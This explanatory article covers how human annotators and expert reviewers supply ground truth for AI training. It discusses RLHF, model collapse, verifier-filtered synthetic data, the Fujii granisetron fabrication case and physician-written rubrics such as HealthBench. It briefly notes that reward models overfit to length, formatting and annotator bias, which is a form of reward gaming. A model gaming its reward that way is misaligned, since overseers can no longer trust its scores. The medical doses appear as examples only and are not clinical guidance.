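# Human curation and expert review as ground truth in AI training

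## Where people supply ground truth in AI training

In machine learning, ground truth is the answer or label that a training or testing process treats as correct, even if it is wrong. A program that learns to find tumours needs scans on which someone has marked the tumours. A chatbot needs examples of good answers, or a way of telling good answers from bad. People supply much of this material. An annotator is anyone who labels, writes or rates data, whether paid or volunteer. An expert reviewer is someone with professional or research training in the subject who writes, checks or corrects data. Developers use their judgments first to train a model and then to evaluate it, so a mistake in those judgments can go into the model without lowering its score.

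### The stages of training

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, and the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Claude Opus 5, puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 50,000 years to read it all. The sources include public web archives, code repositories, licensed material, physical texts that the company acquired, and chats from users who sent feedback or otherwise allowed their use.

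People therefore choose the sources and set up the filters for such a corpus rather than checking it line by line. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents. In pretraining, the "correct" answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so a false sentence on a web page is ground truth just as much as a true one. Both documents also list synthetic data, meaning text that models wrote. Training on model output repeatedly risks model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

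A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, partly corrects this. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. For the first version, the contractors had to write the prompts too, because customers seldom typed instructions into the raw GPT-3.

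The contractors also compared answers. OpenAI showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, across a set of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs at once. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers in place of people. It gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers fits the chance that a contractor would prefer one to the other:

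$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

During reinforcement learning, which came next, the model answered another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. Training pushed the model towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. These prompts had no human labels, so the contractors' judgement reached them only through the reward model's scores, whether those scores were right or wrong.

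Training recipes have since grown longer. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) adds a step called mid-training, which prepares the model for reinforcement learning. Developers now also ask professionals for rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer to a particular question.

Testing also needs people, who either write questions with reference answers and check that those answers are correct, or judge the model's output directly. OpenAI's contractors judged output directly, and they preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's human training data covered only a few tens of thousands of prompts. The same contractors had supplied that data, so Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group that had produced none of it. This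 group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but both groups came from the same vendors, so the check shows only that the result did not depend on 40 particular people. At Anthropic in 2026, crowd workers still choose between answers, and they also do safety evaluation and adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

### Three things that bear one name

In remote sensing, the phrase "ground truth" has been used since the 1960s for checks made on the ground, such as walking into a field to see whether it holds the wheat that an aerial image suggests. The modern technical definition is much weaker. The *ground truth* entry in AKIT, an Estonian glossary of information security, reproduces two definitions from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. One describes annotations "taken to be correct", which people may refine as new information turns up. The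 other includes a note that the term does not imply a consistent match between the labels and the real values.

In practice, "ground truth" can mean a measured outcome, an expert's judgement or the consensus of a group. A measured outcome is something that happened or that an instrument recorded, such as a laboratory finding cancer cells in a tissue sample. An expert's judgement is what a trained person concluded from the evidence. Consensus is the label a group settled on, often by majority vote. Medical imaging uses the term for measured outcomes and for expert judgements, so two datasets can both be described as having ground truth when only one includes biopsy results. Moore and Toumpanakis, in *Ground truth*, an entry in the radiology reference Radiopaedia, note that the label on a scan sometimes comes from pathology or laboratory results and sometimes from the opinion of experienced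 radiologists.

Measurement still involves human choice. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When the investigators regrouped the same pixels into five coarser types and trained again, accuracy rose to 92%. The three researchers argue from cases like this that every ground truth is a human construction, and that developers should say how they built theirs and what other choices would have produced.

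They are right about the choices, but some ground truths are still better founded than others, because they differ in what could prove a label wrong. For example, a biopsy can show that a radiologist was mistaken, while a second radiologist can only disagree with the first.

When ground truth is a consensus among annotators, there may be no further standard to check it against. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so in more than a quarter of comparisons the label depended on who made it. Some of that disagreement is carelessness and some is difference in taste. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out two ways of scoring such data. A "global" ground truth counts any annotation that departs from the consensus label as an error, while an "individual" one uses each annotator's own validated reading as the standard, so two people can differ and both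 be right. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a history and social theory of annotation, goes further and calls the ground truth behind machine learning essentially a construct of human consensus. That seems about right for questions of tone or helpfulness, but when the answer affects a patient, ground truth can't rest on consensus alone.

### The right dose of granisetron

Anaesthetists give patients the drug granisetron around the time of surgery to prevent nausea and vomiting. Suppose a medical test for AI models asks what dose prevents them after an operation. What should the reference answer be?

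Much of the published evidence came from one Japanese anaesthetist, Yoshitaka Fujii. In his trials, doses up to 20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight did little, while higher doses worked very well. In trials from other centres, low and high doses worked about equally well.

Carlisle (2012), in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, analysed Fujii's trials separately from other authors' trials. Patients given granisetron had 0.64 times the risk of nausea of patients not given it in the other authors' trials, and 0.40 times the risk in Fujii's. The drug still worked when Carlisle removed Fujii's data, but less well. Fujii's trials also agreed with one another too closely. For nausea, I², the share of the variation between trials that goes beyond chance, was 66% among the other authors' trials and zero among Fujii's. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of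 quality would have wrongly trusted Fujii's trials over the others.

In 2018 a journal retracted its remaining papers by Fujii, including a trial comparing doses of granisetron in patients who were already vomiting. The *Retraction notice to "Treatment of postoperative emetic symptoms with granisetron..."* (2018) cites "overwhelming evidence of fabrication".

Measured outcomes now somewhat favour the low dose but don't settle the matter. Morimoto, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Association of a Fixed 1 mg Dose of Granisetron*, reviewed the records of 377 patients who had keyhole bowel surgery at one Japanese hospital. The 101 who received 1 mg got a median of 18.3 micrograms per kilogram, within the range that Fujii had reported as ineffective. Within a day, 33.7% of them felt sick or vomited, against 46.7% of the rest, and after adjustment for age, sex and other factors their odds were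 about a third as high. But the anaesthetists chose who got the drug, both groups needed rescue medicine about equally often, and a re-analysis with different weights could not rule out that the drug made no difference. The study also had no higher-dose group for comparison.

Expert judgement depends on what the expert has read. An anaesthetist who learned the dose from Fujii's papers would say in good faith that 1 mg is too little for anyone over 50 kilograms, but a colleague who knows Carlisle's analysis would not. A data company could hire either, since both are fully qualified.

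The consensus depends on which sources one consults. A count of published trials favours Fujii, whose group accounts for 28 of the 44 granisetron trials that reported nausea in Carlisle's analysis. The official Japanese package insert recommends a fixed 1 mg whatever the patient's weight. International guidelines recommend combining several kinds of prevention for patients at moderate or high risk, so a single number may not be the right answer for them. It is reasonable for a test to store "1 mg" as its reference answer, but it should also record where the number came from and when, because a model that gives a different answer may be repeating fabricated data or following the guidelines.

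### Curation, annotation and review

That example involved three kinds of work, which people in the industry often don't distinguish between. Curation means selecting and correcting existing data, such as dropping Fujii's trials from a medical corpus. Annotation means making new labels. Högberg and colleagues describe experienced neurologists who spent hours painting regions onto slices of brain images, and developers then treated those regions as ground truth. Review means checking the results of curation or annotation and accepting, rejecting or amending them.

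The same person may both annotate and curate a dataset, but curation errors can be harder to find. A reviewer can catch an annotator's mistake by looking at the scan again, while a curator's decision may leave no trace. One widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, with labels from a North American field guide. Its compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones and kept no record of which they were. That is sensible caution for someone picking mushrooms, but it leaves an unknown number of wrong labels in the ground truth, and a reviewer with only the finished dataset can't find them.

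### From crowds to professionals

Early labelling was cheap and done on a huge scale. ImageNet, a 2009 collection of labelled photographs, used about 49,000 workers in 167 countries to confirm whether a given thing appeared in a picture. By 2022 OpenAI was working closely with about 40 contractors, giving them detailed instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Such ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not dependable enough, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write one. The feature follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred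 people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Katya's next job was rating chatbot conversations, which she started on a Sunday evening and continued until she had to sleep.

Katya worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes doctors, lawyers and engineers who teach and grade models through such platforms. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also finds underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this on the side, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and no job among these workers.

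We can partly determine by measurement whether human curation and expert review bring a model closer to the truth. This means measuring whether a human check adds information the model lacked, whether the model learns it, how often the expert is wrong, and how much it costs to find out.

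## What outside review does to models trained on AI-generated data

Synthetic data is cheap, and developers can make as much of it as they like. But a model that trains on its own output learns nothing new about the world from it and repeats its own mistakes. Outside review can change this. Researchers study such review using the concept of a verifier, any outside checker, human or machine, that accepts or rejects synthetic data before training. The mathematics is clearest for very simple models, for which researchers can determine where repeated review leads.

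### How collapse happens

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens without a verifier. One model trains on human data and generates a new dataset, a second model trains on that dataset and generates another, and so on. In early collapse, the models lose information about rare events. In late collapse, they settle on output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

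Rare events go first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose a certain word follows a certain phrase once in 1,000 times, and a model writes 1,000 continuations of the phrase for its successor to learn from. The chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the successor gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it either. Because lost words can't come back, only one continuation is left after enough rounds.

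Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out the speed of this process. Let *S* be the chance that two continuations picked at random are the same word, so that 1 − *S* measures variety. If each model trains only on *n* continuations from the model before it, then after *m* rounds the average variety is

$$1 - S_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m (1 - S_0)$$

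Variety halves in about 690 rounds when a phrase has 1,000 examples, but in about seven when it has ten. Even a huge corpus contains many phrases that occur only a few times, and these collapse quickly. The surviving word is usually a common one, since each word's chance of surviving equals its share of the original data.

Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of error besides chance in sampling. The model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. All three kinds of error can build up from round to round.

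They also tested a language model, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on a standard Wikipedia dataset, then had each generation write the training data for the next. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about the building of medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. In another version of the experiment, each round's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and the damage was minor. That version also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the original data may not be the only reason for the difference.

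### Keeping the real data

That second version suggests that the trouble comes largely from discarding the human data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two policies. Under "replace", each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, while under "accumulate" it is added to the earlier data, including the original data.

Their mathematics uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and estimates the weights from noisy examples. Under replacement, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error of the first model, so it grows without limit. Under accumulation it is

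$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

After ten rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the squared error by 10, and accumulating it by only 1.55. When data accumulates, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its noise moves the estimate a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

Experimental results were mostly consistent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so "real" data here means only the original data. Test error rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. A model of molecular shapes showed similar results. With a model that generated faces, error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly,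 and the faces lost small details such as glasses. The amount of data doesn't explain the benefit, because an equal amount of purely synthetic text still made the language models worse.

Whether the face model "collapsed" depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who count at least four uses of the term in the literature, use it to mean error that keeps growing. Shumailov and colleagues include the loss of rare events, which would cover a face model that has stopped drawing glasses. Part of the apparent dispute between the two groups is about which kind of damage to count as collapse.

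Accumulation also requires real data to keep. An old collection is easy to store, but new text from the web mixes human and machine writing. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, object that accumulation depends on being able to tell the two apart. That objection seems to apply to new data but not to an archive from before chatbots. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes reliable detection as still an open problem, but its main result, for the repeated fitting of bell curves, is that collapse can be avoided even as real data vanishes.

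In this regression model, accumulation limits the error but never brings it below that of the first model, because the sum in the formula starts at 1. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a similar result for purely synthetic data, where increasingly large samples can keep the error close to its starting level but can't bring it below that level. To do better than the first model, a developer needs information from another source.

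### A verifier with a belief and a tolerance

A verifier can supply that information even if it only ever says yes or no. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed how. They too use linear regression, where the true answer to a question follows the rule

$$y = x^\top\theta^* + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* is a list of facts about the case, such as a patient's weight and age, *y* is the answer, such as a dose, and θ* is the list of true weights, which nobody knows. The verifier has a belief centre θ_c, which is its own idea of the weights, and a tolerance *r*. It accepts an answer if

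$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

The verifier accepts answers close enough to the one it would have given. The term σ_c allows for ordinary noise, and ‖x‖ is the size of the input. The verifier's bias is the distance between its belief, θ_c, and θ*. The verifier doesn't need to be able to state that belief. This is realistic for human experts, since an anaesthetist can say that a dose looks wrong without writing down a formula for the right one.

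The developer first fits a model to real data and has it generate answers, with random noise added. The verifier rejects some of these answers. The developer then fits a new model to only the accepted answers, uses it to generate the next batch, and repeats the process. The developer does not use the real data directly after the first fit, so without the verifier this would be the "replace" policy that leads to collapse.

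A verifier's rejections carry information because it rejects some answers more often than others. Suppose a model's doses scatter around 15, while the verifier believes the right dose is 20 and accepts anything from 14 to 26. The verifier rejects many of the low doses and hardly any of the high ones, so the accepted doses average more than 15. The next model learns that higher average and so moves towards 20 without being told that number.

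The stricter the verifier's tolerance, the further each round moves the model toward the verifier's belief. Even light review has a strong effect. If the verifier accepts answers within 1.8 standard deviations of its belief, it rejects only about 7% of the answers from a model that nearly agrees with it, yet each round closes about 30% of the remaining gap. With a tolerance of one standard deviation, each round closes about 70%.

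### When one round of review helps

Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

- **Synthetic variance** is the chance error from generating a limited number of answers. It shrinks as the number of accepted answers grows.
- **Verification variance** is what remains, after filtering, of the chance error in the original real data.
- **Verification bias** is the systematic pull towards the verifier's belief, and more data does not reduce it.

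A case with a single unknown number shows how these trade off. Measure everything in standard deviations of the noise, and let the shrinking factor be 0.7. The new estimate is then roughly 70% the old estimate and 30% the verifier's belief. With *n₀* real examples, *n₁* accepted synthetic answers and a verifier whose belief is off by *b*, the error is approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac{0.7}{n_1}}_{\text{synthetic variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{0.49}{n_0}}_{\text{verification variance}} + \underbrace{(0.3\,b)^2}_{\text{verification bias}}$$

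The original model's error was 1/*n₀*. With 100 real examples, that is 0.01, and a round of review with a perfect verifier and plenty of accepted answers cuts it to about 0.005. An imperfect verifier still helps if its belief is off by less than about 0.24. With 10,000 real examples, the belief must be off by less than about 0.024. The better the model already is, the more accurate its reviewer must be for review to help. This is a problem because experts' measured error rates do not shrink as models improve.

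Yi and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with eight unknown weights, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones. One round of review helped when the verifier's bias was small and did harm when it was large, and the change from help to harm came about where the theory predicted.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) found that a stricter verifier does not always produce a better model, even when the verifier measures the error of every answer exactly. A strict verifier leaves fewer answers to learn from. If the model's own errors are large compared with the randomness in its answers, the verifier also mostly passes questions that the model already gets right, which teach it little. A moderate amount of randomness helps because the model then sometimes produces an answer better than its usual one. When training adjusts only some of the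 model's weights, as many fine-tuning methods do to save computation, tightening the verifier's threshold can first lower the error and then raise it.

### Where repeated review leads

If one round of review helps, a developer will want to run more. Yi and colleagues proved what happens then. Write *D_k* for the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's belief after *k* rounds. The distance after one more round is then at most

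$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

Here ρ is the shrinking factor (less than 1), *p* is the number of weights, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *n_k* is the number of accepted answers for each weight in that round. The first part is what remains of the old gap. Each round multiplies it by ρ², so the starting gap shrinks quickly. The second part is the noise from the new batch, which later rounds also shrink. If the batches keep growing, the total goes to zero and the model ends up at θ_c, the verifier's belief. The truth, θ*, does not appear in the formula. Tolerance affects how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

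In the one-number case without noise, the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 0.3, and the model's estimate starts at −1. Each round multiplies the distance between the two estimates by 0.7, so after *k* rounds the model's estimate is 0.3 − 1.3 × 0.7^k.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth | Distance from the verifier's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.300 |
| 2 | −0.337 | 0.337 | 0.637 |
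| 4 | −0.012 | 0.012 | 0.312 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.153 |
| 8 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Limit | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

(A constant factor is a simplification. In the full model the pull is stronger when the gap is large, so the early rounds would go faster.)

The model is almost exactly right after four rounds, and then it gets worse. A developer who doesn't know the truth has no obvious way to tell that they should stop at round four. The last column shows that if the experts who filtered the training data also mark the test, the model's score improves in every round, including those in which its answers move away from the truth.

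Review still helped here, because it reduced the error from 1 to 0.3. But a model that started with an error of −0.2 would also end at 0.3, which is worse. Whether the same reviewer improves a model or harms it therefore depends on how accurate the model was to begin with.

A reviewing anaesthetist who learned the dose of granisetron from Fujii's fabricated trials would tend to reject answers recommending 1 mg and accept those recommending higher doses, and the model would drift towards the fabricated result. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help if they had all read the same papers.

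Yi and colleagues also considered a verifier that rejects answers in only one direction, such as one that rejects doses above some limit but never rejects a low one. Each batch then loses only its highest answers, so the average tends to fall. The estimate never settles and, after enough rounds, drops below any chosen number. Real doses can't go below zero, but the result is a reason for caution about telling reviewers to look for only one kind of mistake. Reviewers who only strike out overconfident claims could teach a model to hedge everything.

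If the verifier's belief is exactly right, the model converges on the truth, even though the verifier never supplies it. This takes repeated rounds, because a single round moves the model only part of the way, even with unlimited synthetic data.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on two kinds of neural network. They trained the first, which generated images of handwritten digits, on only 500 real images, then ran 40 rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. The verifier was another network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones. For each digit, the 10% of images it scored highest went into the next round.

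The measure of image quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Without a verifier, the images degraded badly. With the strongest verifier, the distance fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images.

The strongest verifier had trained on 60,000 real images, so the result doesn't show that 500 images are nearly as good as 60,000. It shows that information can pass from the verifier to the generator through acceptances and rejections alone, with some loss. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some led to early plateaus or made the generator worse. When the generator began with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but brought no improvement, because the verifier no longer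 had any information the generator lacked.

A second measure, based on likelihood (how well the model accounts for real images it has not seen), showed the reversal that the theory predicts. In runs of 50 rounds, it improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111, against 92.12 for a model trained on all the real data (again, lower is better). Meanwhile the digits kept looking sharper, so someone inspecting them one at a time would have seen only improvement. The verifier scored how real each image looked and could not reward variety, so it tended to reject the harder kinds of digit.

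In the other test, which used language, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of XSUM, a large set of news articles with short summaries. The model then wrote summaries for the training articles, and the top eighth became the next round's training data. Over 15 rounds, performance on separate test articles rose at first and then levelled off. Without filtering, performance fluctuated around its starting point but did not collapse.

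This test is weaker evidence about human review than it might seem, because the verifier had the human-written reference summaries and scored each generated summary by the words it shared with the reference. A developer with those references could train on them directly. The test shows that a model can learn from a well-chosen selection of its own writing. It can't show what a mistaken reviewer would do to a language model, because it treated the reference summaries as correct and used the same word-overlap measure to choose the training data and to judge the result.

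Outside review can also do more than accept or reject a model's outputs. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system in which a model invents the questions and a strong, verified labeller supplies the answers. Every round's answers stay in the training set, and each new model starts from the same base model rather than from its predecessor. An answer gives the model far more information than an acceptance does, but a person or a stronger model has to write it.

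### Selecting what people like

Much of the filtering of synthetic data happens without anyone intending to check it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, point out that these enlarged pictures went into JourneyDB, a dataset for training further models. They asked what happens if this cycle of generating, picking and training continues.

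They modelled the choice with an extended version of the formula that OpenAI used for its contractors' rankings. Each output *x* has a reward *r(x)*, and the chance that a user picks it from *K* options is proportional to *e^{r(x)}*. When *K* is very large, a round of selection and retraining multiplies each output's probability by *e^{r(x)}*, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose that half of a model's pictures are sunsets and half are street scenes, and that users only mildly prefer sunsets, giving them a reward 1 higher. After one round 73% of the pictures are sunsets, after two 88%, and after five more than 99%.

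Ferbach and colleagues proved that this happens in general when a model trains only on selected output. The average reward rises towards its maximum, and the variation in reward shrinks to zero. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to how much the rewards still vary, so it shrinks as selection reduces that variation. In the large-*K* case, *t* rounds of selection have the same effect as the kind of reinforcement learning OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for drifting from the original model. Each further round therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty.

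In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round it made 50,000 images, and a selection step kept 2,500. When the selection favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator ended up making aeroplanes. When it favoured images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class, the ten classes still became unequal in size, apparently because some are easier to recognise than others. A quality filter that looks neutral can likewise shift the balance between subjects that are easy to judge and those that are hard to judge.

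Real data counters this if it is mixed in at every round of training. With a mix of two-thirds real and one-third selected synthetic images, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how far such a model can drift from the real data. Their proof requires the synthetic share to be below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of images to choose from, so with four images it covers mixes that are less than a quarter synthetic. Mixes with a larger synthetic share may also be stable.

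Keeping the original data in the training set is not enough to preserve variety when a filter selects which outputs to add. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied the accumulation policy with a filter that keeps the outputs closest to a fixed target. Variety still falls to zero, though more slowly than under replacement. After *t* rounds, the original data is only one part in *t* + 1 of the total, and everything newer has been through the same filter. Their example is a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own patients. It rejects records of conditions it rarely sees because they look wrong, so the model loses the cases where the hospital needed help. They propose that several hospitals build a common reference without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

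All this assumes that curators are sincere. When hostile curators choose against real users' wishes, the model may stop improving for those users. Wei and Zhang (2025) found in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

### What linear models leave out

The theorem about convergence on the verifier's belief concerns linear regression, which has one correct list of weights, so "further from the truth" always has a meaning. Language models differ because, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no single true model of a language. Their framework fits a question about a dose much better than a request for a condolence letter, where reviewers with different beliefs could all be right.

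The proof also assumes that the synthetic questions point in fixed, perpendicular directions. Sheen and Zhou note that this reduces the whole task to a set of independent one-number problems, each like the example in the table. Simulations by Yi and colleagues with random questions gave broadly similar results, but these were still linear. A language model uses the same parameters for many subjects, so correcting its answers on cardiology could change its answers on law, and the theorem doesn't describe such effects.

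The language models that Shumailov, Gerstgrasser, Yi and their colleagues tested were also tiny by current standards, with at most 135 million parameters. The exact thresholds, such as the 0.24 above, come from the toy case and shouldn't be applied elsewhere. The general mechanism is more believable, because it needs only a model that learns from accepted answers and a reviewer who accepts some kinds of answers more readily than others.

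The theorem's least realistic assumption may be that the reviewer has an opinion on every question and never changes it. Human experts know some subjects well and others hardly at all, and they can look things up. An anaesthetist who read Carlisle's analysis between two rounds would start accepting the 1 mg answers, and the model would begin to move back toward them.

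## How expert judgement becomes a training signal

The simplest training signal comes from a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, but experts can supply much more. An anaesthetist who knows that 1 mg of granisetron is usually enough could write a model answer, choose the better of two answers, list what a good answer should contain, or set a question that a computer can mark. Each method gives the model different information and leaves out part of what the anaesthetist knows.

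### Written answers

When a developer fine-tunes a model on expert answers, training raises the probability of each word in the answer, given the question and the words before it. The model learns a lot from each answer, including facts, order and tone. But every word counts about equally, so in a medical answer the dose gets no more weight than the polite opening sentence. The model also sees only good answers, so it gets no feedback on the bad ones it would have written itself.

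An expert's answer also leaves out much of what experts think relevant. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked physicians in China to answer 285 medical cases, and other physicians marked the answers against 30 criteria written for each case. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30. Some omissions were probably good judgement, since a doctor who covers 30 points may lose the patient's attention, but a model that imitates the answers can't learn what they leave out.

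The evidence on how well this kind of training works is mixed. In *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 3,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical test described below, along with a clinician's ideal answer and the marking criteria for each. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers per question, and the researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The model's score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other questions. By contrast, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model of the same size whose HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1 after fine-tuning on a public collection of answers. So the method can generalise, and the choice of answers probably matters a great deal.

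### Choices between two answers

Experts can choose between answers more quickly than they can write them. But a reward model trained on their choices, like the one OpenAI built from its contractors' rankings, learns only which kinds of answer they prefer, not their reasons for preferring them.

If the anaesthetist prefers an answer because it gives the right dose, but that answer is also longer and has bullet points, the choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that reward models tend to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases, and need large numbers of comparisons.

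Preference labels also depend on who chooses. Lyu and colleagues took 7,034 medical questions from public collections, each with two answers and a preference label that mostly came from ordinary users. Three physicians judged each pair again. They often disagreed with one another, but they disagreed more with the original labels, matching them only 60% to 64% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. A reward model trained on the public's choices would therefore have learned preferences quite different from those of doctors.

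### Tasks that a computer can mark

For some tasks, the expert can write a question with either a reference answer or a program that checks the result. The model then makes many attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The expert does the work once and the computer can mark any number of attempts, which is why this method has worked so well in mathematics and programming.

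The model learns whatever produces the right result. Two answers that end in "1 mg" get the same reward, even if one follows from Carlisle's analysis and the other is a guess. Many medical questions, such as how to prevent vomiting in a high-risk patient, have no single result that a computer can check.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic test is a rubric with one criterion. Adding criteria extends the method to answers that can be partly right, but a person or model then has to decide whether an answer meets each one.

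### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known medical test of this kind. It has 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by models. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the physicians came from 60 countries and that 1,000 of the conversations form a harder subset, HealthBench-Hard.

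Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points are for things a good answer should do and negative points for things it should avoid. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 in the official version, reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}$$

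Suppose a question has three criteria, worth +10, +5 and −8, and an answer meets the first and the last. Meeting a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes, so the score is (10 − 8)/(10 + 5) = 2/15, or about 13%. Without the mistake it would have been 67%. An answer that met only the negative criterion would score −8/15. The overall result is the average score over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

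The physicians write the criteria before the test begins. A model then uses them to grade, so the score depends on both the criteria and how the model applies them.

### One question, from checklist to update

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used such rubrics to train models as well as test them. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. Rubrics written by physicians are scarce, so they had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer in place of an expert.

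One of the medical questions concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to each category, is roughly this:

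| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Says what the acid measurement means | Optional | 0.3 |
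| Avoids giving the full dose with no warning | Pitfall | 0.9 |

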